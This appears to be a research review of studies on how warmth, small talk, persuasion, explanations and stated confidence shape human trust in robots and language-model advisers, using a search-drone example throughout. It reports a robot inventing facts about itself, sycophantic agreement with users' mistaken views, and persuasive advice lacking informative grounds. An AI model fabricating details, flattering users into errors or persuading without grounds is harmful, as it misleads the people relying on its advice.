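Pineda, Brown and Huang (2025), in *See You Later, Alligator*, had 58 people assemble plastic pipes with the help of an industrial robot arm that had no face. Participants asked aloud for the yellow and green pipes, and the arm fetched them. For 29 people, the robot only confirmed these requests. For the other 29, it also used a language model (GPT-4o) to make small talk about an interest the participant had named beforehand, such as travel or music.

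The software recognised pipe requests by keywords and confirmed them with prepared phrases, so the language model handled only the social conversation. Following the first few requests, the robot could start small talk after every second one. It always let the person end the conversation.

People reported much more rapport with the talkative robot. The published test statistic implies a very large difference, about two and a half standard deviations. But they were no more willing to work with the robot again, and the difference in boredom fell just short of statistical significance. They also took longer to finish, though both groups spent almost the same time actively working, so the extra minutes were idle.

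All 29 people replied to the small talk, 21 of them at the robot's first question, and they answered 87% of its questions overall. Seventeen asked it questions of their own, and 19 kept chatting after requesting the last pipe. (The paper gives this as 73%, but 19 of 29 is 66%.) Facial-expression software detected more happiness and more contempt in this group.

Some participants kept talking out of curiosity, but others felt they had to. One, who had wanted to finish, said afterwards, "I could have just been like, no, give me the thing". Another said of the robot's questions, "I feel bad stopping it since the task was done". The robot's design probably contributed to this sense of obligation, since it kept asking questions and never ended a conversation itself.

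The arm gave no advice, and Pineda and colleagues did not measure trust or reliance. Someone who feels rude ignoring a robot's question might also feel rude ignoring its recommendation, but answering a question takes a few seconds, whereas following bad advice can send a search volunteer on an hour's needless climb. The researchers suggest that future work look at possible benefits of rapport, such as tolerance of robot errors. That tolerance could be a drawback when a robot gives advice, because people need to notice errors and respond to them.

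The small talk also included invented facts. When a participant asked whether it was the robot she had seen near an archway on campus, the robot replied, "Yes, that's likely me. I'm often around here." It had no information about where it was, and its instructions had encouraged it to make up details about itself. This did no harm in a chat about pipes, but a drone might report a thermal camera reading in the same voice it uses for invented small talk.

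### A responsive robot and higher stated trust

Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured trust in a pilot study with a mobile social robot called Misty II. Participants had to find out who had taken a missing laboratory robot and where it was. The first puzzle had 24 suspects. Misty had the culprit's identity but could answer only yes-or-no questions about the person's appearance. In the second, participants worked out the location from technical logs. Misty had access to neither the logs nor the answer, so it could offer only general help with reasoning.

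A neutral version of the robot answered questions and checked in briefly after long silences. A responsive version also offered help without being asked, encouraged people, and commented on their apparent mood with remarks such as "I can tell you're frustrated, don't worry!" Both versions ran without a human operator.

Participants then filled in two trust questionnaires, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. One focused on how people had felt during the interaction, and the other on how well they thought the robot had performed. The table shows the results for the 24 people in the main analysis.

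| | Neutral robot (10 people) | Responsive robot (14 people) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust felt during the interaction | 39 | 67 | 0.004 |
| Trust in the robot's performance | 59 | 77 | 0.022 |
| Overall accuracy on the puzzles | 60% | 66% | 0.47 |
| Identified the right suspect | 3 of 10 | 9 of 14 | 0.10 |
| Robot's turns with helpful guidance | 68% | 84% | below 0.001 |
| Robot's turns with unhelpful contributions | 8% | 2% | 0.003 |

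The gaps in trust were large, at about 1.3 and 1.0 standard deviations. After the researchers adjusted for people's earlier attitudes to robots and whether English was their first language, the gaps were about 16 and 14 points. Heron and Lau conclude that the tone and quality of the interaction affected trust more than task success did.

Stated trust rose without a reliable gain in performance, but some of the extra trust may have been deserved, so the experiment does not show that trust rose more than it should have. The responsive robot gave more helpful guidance and less unhelpful guidance, so the two versions differed in the quality of their help. People with the responsive version also succeeded about twice as often on the puzzle that depended on the robot, although a group of 24 is too small to tell whether that was luck.

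The researchers also found that people trusted the robot more when a larger share of its turns expressed empathy, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.65 for the two questionnaires. The neutral robot never expressed empathy, so these correlations partly reflect the difference between the groups and do not show that empathy itself caused the higher trust.

The main analysis left out five of the 29 participants because speech recognition had failed in more than 60% of their exchanges. Including them shrank the estimated effect to about 7 points on each questionnaire, and both 95% intervals included zero. Heron and Lau argue that a robot that cannot understand people cannot respond to them, so the failed sessions did not test responsiveness. That is fair if the aim is to measure the effect of responsiveness when conversation works. But they acknowledge that the robot's manner may itself have affected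 whether conversation worked, in which case leaving people out could exaggerate the benefit. The small-talk study also excluded five people because its speech recognition could not handle their accents. Someone designing a robot for use on a windy hillside would need to know about failed conversations too.

Neither puzzle gives a measure of reliance. Everyone had to depend on the robot in the first, and the researchers do not report how often people acted on its suggestions in the second. People also rated their trust only once, after both puzzles, so we can't tell whether they trusted Misty less on the second, where it did not know the answer. Trust that is specific in Lee and See's sense would be lower there.

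The first puzzle could be adapted to test reliance. The robot matched questions to a fixed list of features, so it sometimes answered wrongly when someone asked about "orange hair" and the list said "red hair". Researchers could introduce such errors equally in both versions and count how often they lead people to cross out the guilty suspect.

### Warmth with accuracy held fixed

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, came closer to that design, but with a chatbot rather than a robot. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions online and showed them the chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. One question was which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot's answer was Asian elephants.

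Roughly half of the participants saw a neutral chatbot, and the rest saw a warm one. To keep the content the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers. Each rewritten answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could send the chatbot more messages, search the web or consult another AI tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

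The next table gives the effect of warmth as odds ratios, calculated from the paper's coefficients. A ratio above 1 means people with the warm chatbot were more likely to do the thing described.

| | Odds ratio, warm against neutral | Approximate 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 | 0.030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.8 | 0.057 |
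| Answered correctly, all questions | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.6 | 0.225 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.4 | 0.347 |
| Visited an ordinary website | 0.6 | 0.1 to 3.1 | 0.502 |
| Visited another AI tool | 1.3 | 0.3 to 5.7 | 0.751 |

Warmth made people more likely to agree with wrong answers (odds ratio 2.1, p = 0.030), an effect that would raise a person's chance of agreeing from 50% to about 67%. This is the best evidence here that a friendly manner can increase over-reliance when accuracy stays the same, but it is only one of several related tests. When the researchers analysed right and wrong answers together, warmth had no significant effect on agreement (p = 0.077).

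Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth matters most when the chatbot is wrong, because people then find conflicting information elsewhere and settle their doubts by siding with the chatbot. Their figures don't establish this, since the effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right and only just missed significance. A simpler reading is that warmth makes people somewhat more agreeable in general, which would help them with an accurate adviser and harm them with a poor one.

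People could agree with more wrong answers without a clear loss of accuracy because each question had four options, and someone who resisted the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. The estimate suggests lower accuracy on questions the chatbot got wrong, but it is too imprecise to count as a finding. Participants gave no answer before they saw the chatbot's, so agreement does not measure how often they changed their minds, and some may already have believed the wrong answer.

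The researchers found no sign that warmth reduced checking, but the intervals are wide enough to allow a large effect in either direction. Most of the variation in checking was between people. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Those who said they trusted chatbots checked outside sources less and agreed with the chatbot more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. One wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it".

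In this study, participants who reported more trust in the chatbot also relied on it more. However, they reported their trust after the task, so the task may have influenced it. The researchers also adjusted for trust when they estimated the effect of warmth. If the chatbot's warmth raised trust, that adjustment would have hidden part of the effect.

People who checked a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, but those who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict, and some of the answers they marked wrong were defensible. In one question, they asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. They counted 2009 (France) as right and 2000 (Estonia) as wrong, because Estonia's law had not described access that way.

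People noticed the warmth but seldom mentioned it as a reason for trusting the chatbot. They rated the warm version at 5.7 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one at 4.8, so even the neutral version seemed fairly friendly and the difference between them was modest. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the answers, only seven people mentioned the chatbot's manner, and four of them gave it as a reason for distrust.

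### If warmth also made the advice worse

Yazan and colleagues could keep accuracy fixed because the warm chatbot only reworded finished answers. Training a model to be warm changes the model that produces the answers, so it may change their content as well as their tone. For example, a model rewarded for pleasing people might become more sycophantic and endorse a user's mistaken belief. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted language-model financial adviser more, although its guidance was worse.

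If an adviser became less accurate and people also accepted its advice more readily, the two effects would multiply. Suppose a neutral adviser is wrong in 20 of every 100 answers and a person accepts half of those errors, or 10. If warmth raises the share of errors she accepts to 67%, she accepts about 13. If the adviser is instead wrong in 30 answers, with no change in manner, she accepts 15. If both happen, she accepts about 20, twice as many as at the start. The fall in accuracy is hypothetical, and the 67% holds only if the odds ratio from the chatbot experiment applies to her.

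The experiment did not find that warmth reduces checking, but sycophancy could. Yazan and colleagues cite research showing that people tend not to check results that confirm what they already believe. Suppose the search volunteer mentions that she favours the ridge, and the drone's model warmly agrees even though the probability map points to the gully. The model has confirmed her view, so she has little reason to ask for the map. A sycophantic model would therefore concentrate its errors where people are least likely to look for them. These errors would not show up in a switch rate, because she never changes her answer.

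### Robots with language models that try to persuade

Jones and colleagues linked flattery to successful arguments in text chats. For the pilot study *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) connected the humanoid robot Pepper to a version of GPT-4. Twelve people each made three decisions with it, dividing 100 Swiss francs among fictional charities, 20 lessons among school subjects, and 400 grams of food among the ingredients of a meal. After each first choice, the robot argued for whichever option had received the least, and the participant could question it before choosing again.

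People complied in 22 of 36 attempts, most often with the meal (9 of 12) and least often with the charities (6 of 12). The robot usually asked for small changes, such as moving 10 francs, and it complimented people whether they complied or not. With each scenario, participants tended to agree more strongly that they had come to like and trust the robot more. Their general attitudes to the topics did not appear to change.

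The pilot tested the method, and its sample was too small for statistical conclusions. Everyone heard the robot before making a second choice, so we don't know how many people would have changed their allocation anyway. Most of the choices also had no right answer, and people may have moved 10 imaginary francs just to be polite. The compliance rate is therefore weak evidence about over-reliance. But the robot based its recommendation only on what the person had picked least, so its advice contained no information about which allocation was best.

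One participant complied with all three of Pepper's suggestions even though she said she would not use it in real life at all. She found the robot unpersuasive because the interaction felt "too robot-like". She was the only one of the 12 participants who had interacted with robots before.

The transcripts also showed that speech recognition made mistakes in 92 of the participants' 234 inputs (39%). In about two-thirds of those cases, the robot's reply still fitted the conversation and participants did not notice the mistake. This kept the conversation going but took away a clue that the robot had misheard them. If a drone mishears "I've searched the ridge" as "I'll search the ridge", an encouraging reply would suit either sentence and could hide the mistake.

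The same research group later proposed a theory of such encounters, the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model, in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026). Researchers cannot script what a language model will say, but they can control the information they give it. The theory sorts this information into three kinds: self-knowledge, such as the agent's role and personality; user-knowledge, such as a person's age and preferences; and context-knowledge, such as facts about the decision. In this theory, the information shapes what the agent says and how it says it. People then form attitudes to the agent and its message, and those attitudes determine whether they change their minds or behaviour.

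In a first test, which used text and no robot, 113 people made decisions about fitness, nutrition and investment online with an agent based on GPT-4. The researchers varied the agent's three kinds of knowledge and measured how far people moved their allocations towards its recommendation. Giving the agent information about the user or the decision made it more persuasive. People's attitudes to the agent statistically mediated most of this effect, and were linked in turn to their attitudes to the message.

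Giving the agent an outgoing, assertive and expressive personality had no significant effect. This was the closest the test came to varying sociability, but Vonschallen and colleagues warn that the personality instructions may have been too weak, and the sample too small, to reveal an effect. Giving the agent knowledge about the user did help, whereas personalising the replies added less than half a point in the much larger political study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The agent here, unlike the one in that study, also had transcripts of its earlier conversations with the person, and a recommendation about diet or exercise may gain more from personal details than an argument about government policy does.

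In the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model, persuasion succeeds when people change their feelings, beliefs or behaviour, whether or not the advice was right. To predict over-reliance, the model would need to separate acceptance of right advice from acceptance of wrong advice. In the researchers' test, agents without context-knowledge sometimes made up recommendations, while those with it gave more accurate ones and were more persuasive. Because accuracy and persuasiveness rose together, some of the extra compliance was probably warranted. The researchers also propose telling an agent about its own limitations so that it holds back from advice outside its competence, but they did not test this.

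### What 86 studies of robots with language models measured

In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies in which people interacted with a real or simulated robot that used a language model. They searched two large research databases and four other publications, and excluded chatbots without bodies. Most of the studies date from 2024 and 2025.

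The review sorts the measures in these studies into nine groups. Three are objective: task speed, task accuracy and the performance of the language model itself. The others include people's experience of the robot, its perceived intelligence and human likeness, usability, safety and mental workload. None of the nine is reliance or overtrust. Many studies did measure liking, however, with a standard questionnaire on how likeable, intelligent and safe a robot seems.

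The review has no category for over-reliance among its measures, so researchers cannot use them to compare it across the 86 studies. Some of the studies may still have recorded whether people followed wrong advice, since such a measure could be listed under another heading. The review also mentions trust in several places and lists keeping it at an appropriate level among the field's challenges.

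Wang and colleagues also report that better dialogue consistently led people to rate robots as more intelligent. Higher ratings of intelligence went with more reversals in the simulated drone strikes, so good conversation might increase reliance by making a robot seem competent, even if people feel no particular warmth towards it. Researchers could test this by having a robot speak fluently to one group and haltingly to another. Both groups would rate its intelligence before its first recommendation, then receive the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

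## A robot that justifies its guidance to a human teammate

An explanation might give people a way to judge a robot's advice, which the robot's warmth does not. In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023) tested simulated drones that explained their guidance to a human teammate when it was likely to surprise the teammate. The drones used no language model. Software built their explanations from the same calculations as the guidance, so the study offers a comparison with robots whose explanations come from a language model.

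### A treasure hunt with drones

The task resembles the search for the hiker. A player moves through an on-screen maze of 18 by 27 squares, looking for 25 buried treasures. On each of 60 turns, the player can step to a neighbouring square or dig. Drones fly over the maze with unreliable treasure detectors. A green line shows the route they recommend, and an orange cross marks where they recommend digging. The player can ignore these recommendations.

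Like the search drone's planner, the drones' software keeps a probability map, which it updates by Bayes' rule after every reading. If it treats all 486 squares alike at the start, each has about a 5% chance of holding a treasure. Suppose the detector responds to 80% of treasures and 10% of empty squares. One positive reading then raises a square's probability to about 30%, and a second, independent one raises it to about 78%.

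The software turns the map into advice by solving two Markov decision processes, one to decide where the drones should fly and another to decide what the player should do. A Markov decision process is a standard model of sequential choice with four parts: the possible states (such as where the player is standing), the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each such transition. The software looks for the policy, a rule that picks an action in every state, with the highest expected reward.

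### When a justification is worth giving

The best route can change as readings come in. A player halfway to one square may see the green line point the other way, and may well ignore it. Luebbers and colleagues use "justification" for an explanation given at such a moment to convince the person. They did not want the drones to justify every recommendation, because people stop responding to explanations that come too often.

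Their rule compares the value of a justification, V, with its cost, C, which covers the effort of reading it and the interruption. The drones give a justification when

V − C > 0.

The value depends on two differences between the route the drones now recommend and the one the player expects. The first, D, is the difference in expected reward:

D = |E(recommended route) − E(expected route)|.

The software calculates the first expectation from its current map and the second from its estimate of what the player believes. The other difference, T, measures how far apart the routes are. For every square that lies on one route but not on both, the software works out the square's distance d from the player, then adds up

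T = Σ δ^d,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes nearby squares count for more. Suppose δ is 0.5. If the two routes part immediately and each has its own squares at distances 1, 2 and 3, T is 1.75. If they part later, with separate squares at distances 4, 5 and 6, T is about 0.22. The early change counts eight times as much, which fits earlier findings that people care more about actions close to them.

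The value of the justification is then

V = max(αD, βT, κD + λT),

where the designers choose the weights α, β, κ and λ, and the cost, to suit the task. A large difference of either kind can trigger a justification by itself, and two moderate ones can trigger it together.

The software cannot observe what the player expects, so it assumes they still believe its last guidance. This assumption is wrong if the player doubted that guidance. The rule also has no term for the chance that the new recommendation is wrong, so a change of route can trigger a justification whether a treasure or a false reading caused it.

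To test the timing, Luebbers and colleagues showed videos of the game to ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction, who rated how useful a justification would be at various moments, from 1 to 5. Moments chosen by the rule averaged 4.16, compared with 2.74 for every fourth turn and 2.34 for every turn. The ratings support the timing rule, but the students only watched the game and made no decisions in it.

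### Forecasts and maps

Every justification compared the new route with the old one, which appeared in grey. Some, which the paper calls policy-based, forecast in a sentence either the total number of treasures the player could expect to find on each route or the number of moves to the next treasure. Others, which the paper calls environment-based, showed the probability map before and after the change, switching between the two every 1.5 seconds. The map covered either the whole maze or only the old and new destinations.

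The researchers recruited 104 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the games of 91, after excluding people who found no treasure or were inactive for long periods. Each person played two rounds with one of the four kinds of justification or with none, and each of these five conditions had 17 to 19 people. They earned $3 plus 5 cents per treasure. The table combines the two kinds of forecast and the two kinds of map. Its last two rows use data from the 80 people whose questionnaires the researchers kept.

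| | Forecast | Map | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that matched the drones' advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Matching moves on turns that triggered the rule | 56% | 45% | 49% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Seconds per move | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| Trust in the system (1–7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |
| Perceived intelligence (1–7) | 4.73 | 5.47 | 5.27 |

People who saw forecasts followed the drones more and found more treasure than either other group. But they trusted the drones less than people who saw maps did, and rated them as less intelligent. Players who saw maps also found them more informative and easier to interpret, though they took longer to move. A designer's choice between maps and forecasts would therefore depend on whether they used only a questionnaire or counted only the moves that matched the drones' guidance.

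The forecasts did not clearly persuade people at the moments of surprise. On turns that triggered the rule, 56% of moves matched the advice with a forecast and 49% with no justification, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all turns, the gap was larger, at 83% against 71%. This may be because players who accepted a new route kept to it for several turns, or because forecasts made them more willing to follow the drones in general.

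### What the study did not test

Luebbers and colleagues did not vary how often the drones were right, so the study cannot show whether justifications help people notice bad advice. All the players had competent drones, and those who followed them more found more treasure (a correlation of 0.77), but people who follow all advice would also have followed these drones. Some recommended squares were presumably empty, since the detectors made errors, but the paper doesn't report responses to good and bad recommendations separately.

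The researchers acknowledge that the players would probably have done much worse with incompetent drones. They recommend forecasts when the robot is more competent than the person or time is short, and maps when the person knows more, because they argue that maps make people think for themselves. Players did take longer with maps, which fits this idea. But people can think for longer and still choose badly, and the study gives no evidence that map users would have known which recommendations to reject. On the turns that triggered the rule, map users followed these mostly good drones slightly less often than players who were given no justification, though that gap could also be chance.

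The same group sketched an augmented-reality version that overlays guidance on the user's view of the surroundings. When the drone is confident, a coloured arrow and pin mark the new destination, grey ones mark the old, and a sentence forecasts the benefit of changing course. When it is less confident, the display also lays the probability map over the ground, from purple for low chances to yellow for high ones. The paper reports no user test of this design, which relies on the drone's confidence matching its accuracy. If sun-warmed rocks made the drone wrongly confident about the gully, the volunteer would see the persuasive forecast without the probability map, even though she would need the map most then.

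### Calculated reasons and written reasons

Suppose the drone's map shows a 30% probability that the hiker is in the gully and a 12% probability that they are on the ridge. A justification that states these numbers is faithful, because the drone used them to recommend the gully. It can still be wrong, because warm rocks may have inflated the 30%, which would mislead both the planner and the volunteer.

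A language model's explanation might instead be that lost walkers often follow streams and that the gully offers shelter from the wind. Both points could be true without being part of the planner's calculation. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the language model the planner's numbers and using software to check that the explanation repeats them correctly.

Even in the treasure hunt, some justifications did not come directly from the planner's model. The software estimated the total number of treasures with a rule of thumb that combined the odds at the recommended square with the uncertainty left in the map. It could estimate the number of moves to the next treasure more accurately. Yet the group that saw forecasts of the total had the highest compliance, at 85%.

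People may not notice whether an explanation reflects how a system reached its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses gave an at least partly faithful account of how it had reached its answers, often because it listed steps or sources. Three, who all knew language models well, firmly disagreed, and one of them said it was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

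*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* found something similar. Participants saw answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and said whether the accompanying text helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They said yes for 57% of the reasoning traces and for 83% of the arguments that a different model had written afterwards without access to those traces.

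### Testing language-model explanations on right and wrong answers

Unlike the drone study, both of these papers report experiments in which half of the advice was wrong. Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight two-choice factual questions each, along with responses from a fictional language model called Theta. The responses varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, and linked to sources. Participants did not learn which answers were right. The researchers chose questions that people in a pilot study got wrong more than half the time, so wrong answers often looked more plausible than right ones.

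In the false-trust study, 125 high-school graduates each judged eight answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, earning 25 cents for each correct judgement. They were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and each of the other four also saw a different kind of explanation. One kind gave arguments both for and against the answer.

The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers in each study. The last column is the difference between the two rates, which would be 100 points for someone who accepted every right answer and no wrong ones.

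| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kim and colleagues** | | | |
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |
| ***Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*** | | | |
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | +6.2 |
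| With the full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | +21.0 |
| With a summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | +15.0 |
| With an argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | +16.0 |
| With arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | +20.8 |

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Acceptance rose more for right answers, but the paper does not report a reliable difference between the two. Explanations also made people more confident and less curious. When the answer was wrong and had no sources, 65% of people who saw no explanation wrote a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who saw one. A volunteer who is satisfied with the drone's reasons may likewise never ask to see the thermal image.

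Adding sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The improvement in telling them apart was statistically reliable, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the answer they were given was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to open links, so the links themselves may not explain the whole gap. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant ones might only make an answer look more credible.

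Contradictions helped some people notice errors. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is only about half. People still accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it didn't. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, and none appeared in support of a right answer, where they might have put people off good advice.

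### Arguments on both sides

The results of the false-trust study do not fully match the claims in its abstract that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments raise acceptance whether the answer is right or wrong, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but of right ones by about 14. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Summaries of the traces led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, a pattern that the paper attributes only to two-sided explanations.

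The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was highest, at 47%, when people saw no explanation, and lowest, at 41%, when they saw arguments for both sides. Each acceptance rate in the table comes from only about 100 judgements, and the paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons. The seven-point drop in accepted wrong answers with two-sided explanations could easily be due to chance.

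Still, two-sided explanations might plausibly work, because a person could learn something from how specific the objections are. In the paper's example, the model had solved an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make in such a calculation without identifying one in this solution. If the answer had been wrong, the same request might have turned up the actual mistake. But objections that don't identify a mistake might also unsettle people. Among people who said they knew the solution at once, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw both sides, though these subgroups were small.

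### Plans that looked right

A robot often presents a plan, and a clear plan can seem to need no further justification. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this with software agents based on GPT-3.5. The agents wrote numbered plans for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, and carried them out in a simulation. The 248 participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Depending on their group, they could edit the plan, correct the agent as it worked, do both, or do neither.

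Three of the original plans were good and three were flawed. In the groups that could not edit them, between 81% and 97% of people trusted each good plan, and between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed one. One flawed plan put two transactions, buying euros and then selling dollars, in a single step. The agent carried out only one of them, so it failed every time unless someone fixed the plan.

People's trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, the same as if they had trusted all six plans. Letting people edit the plans made them less confident in the plans, but no better at telling which ones deserved confidence. Editing helped somewhat with the currency plan, but on average it made the good plans worse.

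The figures for the flawed plans probably overstate how misplaced people's trust was, because He and colleagues marked plans against strict criteria for completeness. One flawed plan, for paying a credit card bill, still produced the right result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone. The plan for a trip to Japan was good, so trusting it counted as calibrated trust, but an agent working alone got the trip right only 6% of the time because it usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The robot arm that planned to pick up soup but reached for the cream cheese also failed to carry out a sound plan.

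He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear structure and plausible wording misled people. They did not test this by comparing these plans with messier ones or ones that came with an explanation. But the results show that people can read and even edit a plan without noticing what is wrong with it.

### When explanations help people discriminate

Together, the language-model experiments suggest that an explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong when it includes checkable information that differs between the two. For example, an accurate source may contradict a wrong answer, or two population figures may fail to support the claim they accompany. A fluent argument for the recommendation is a weaker test, because a language model can write one for either a right or a wrong answer.

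One-sided explanations, like persuasion in general, can still improve decisions if the adviser is accurate enough. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to answers that came with sources raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the answer was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the answer was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of model accuracy, explanations would improve people's overall accuracy once the model was right more than about 57% of the time.

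By this reasoning, the treasure-hunt forecasts should make people accept more advice, both right and wrong. "The new route should find nine treasures and the old one seven" reads the same whether the readings behind it are true or false, and a player has no way to check it. The maps give a player slightly more to examine, but they rely on the same detectors. On a real hillside, a probability map could be more useful, because the volunteer might see that the bright patch in the gully is a slab of rock in the sun. A thermal image with the time and place of the reading would serve as a source.

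Researchers could test this by repeating the treasure hunt with faulty detectors in half of the rounds, without telling players which. They would give some players forecasts, others maps and others no justification, and record how often each group accepted good and bad route changes. If maps improved calibration, they would increase rejections of bad changes more than rejections of good ones.

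## Stated confidence and accuracy in a robot teleoperation study

A person and a machine could settle disagreements by each saying how sure they are and going with the more confident answer. *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule, which had already worked well for pairs of people judging images. Participants drove simulated robots by remote control, with a machine adviser that was not a language model.

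The researchers recruited 100 people online and analysed data from 80, after excluding those who were right less than 65% of the time or nearly always gave the same confidence rating. In each of 100 trials, participants used a keyboard to drive two identical-looking robots through a narrow doorway to a traffic cone. One robot responded to the controls 20 to 100 milliseconds later than the other, and participants had to say which responded faster. The software made the difference smaller after two right answers in a row and larger after a wrong one, which kept people right about 70% of the time. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4, saw the adviser's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer.

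The software fixed the adviser's accuracy at 70% and drew its confidence from ratings that 100 earlier participants had given at the same difficulty, without analysing the robots' movements. For 42 people, the ratings came from earlier participants whose confidence was a fairly good guide to whether they were right, while the other 38 saw ratings from participants whose confidence was a poor guide. The two advisers were therefore equally accurate and differed only in how well their confidence indicated whether they were right.

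### Two ways to judge stated confidence

An adviser with perfect confidence calibration is right in 80% of the cases where it states 80%. A common measure of how far an adviser falls short of this is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

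ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Suppose the search drone makes 100 recommendations. It states 90% for 50 of them and is right in 35 (70%), and it states 60% for the other 50 and is right in 30 (60%). The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The result depends partly on how researchers draw the groups, and it does not show whether the adviser was too confident or not confident enough.

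A drone that stated 70% confidence in every recommendation and was right 70% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but the volunteer could not use its confidence to pick out the bad recommendations. The drone would need to state higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong, which *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls discrimination.

Nguyen and colleagues sorted the earlier participants by discrimination, although they call the resulting advisers well and poorly calibrated. They measured discrimination with AUROC2, the probability that a right answer carries higher confidence than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The "well-calibrated" adviser drew on people who scored at least 0.65, and the "poorly calibrated"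 one on people who scored 0.55 or less.

### What the two advisers did to accuracy

| | Well-calibrated adviser | Poorly calibrated adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Changes from a wrong answer to a right one | 42.5% | 28.4% |
| Changes from a right answer to a wrong one | 11.0% | 25.6% |
| Accuracy when the team took the more confident answer | 75.0% | 70.5% |

People made better use of the adviser whose confidence was informative. The paper describes the first two rows as shares of all changes, but those shares should add up to 100% because people had only two robots to choose from. They add up to about 54% for both advisers, perhaps because people who never changed an answer were counted as zero. If so, about 80% of changes were improvements with the well-calibrated adviser and 53% with the other.

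The paper also reports an accuracy of 64.3% for the rule with the well-calibrated adviser, compared with 60.2% when participants made the final choice. It does not explain why this differs from the 75.0% in the table, but the figures are consistent if the lower ones cover only disagreements. Two independent judges who are each right 70% of the time are both right in 49% of trials and disagree in 42%. Settling those disagreements correctly 64.3% of the time gives an overall accuracy of 76%, close to the reported 75%. By the same arithmetic, using the poorly calibrated adviser's confidence settled disagreements correctly about 51% of the time, no better than chance. On this reading, the rule's advantage over letting people decide was about four points in disagreements but less than two points across all trials.

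Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the poorly calibrated adviser hurt the team. They combined its answers with those of each participant who had faced the same delays, and found that the more accurate member of each pair did slightly better alone than the pair did under the rule. The adviser's misplaced confidence had overridden correct answers from the person. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for this difference, but its t statistic of −1.15 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.25. Since participants were correct about 70% of the time on their own, the safer conclusion is that this adviser brought the team no benefit.

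### How an overconfident adviser lowers accuracy

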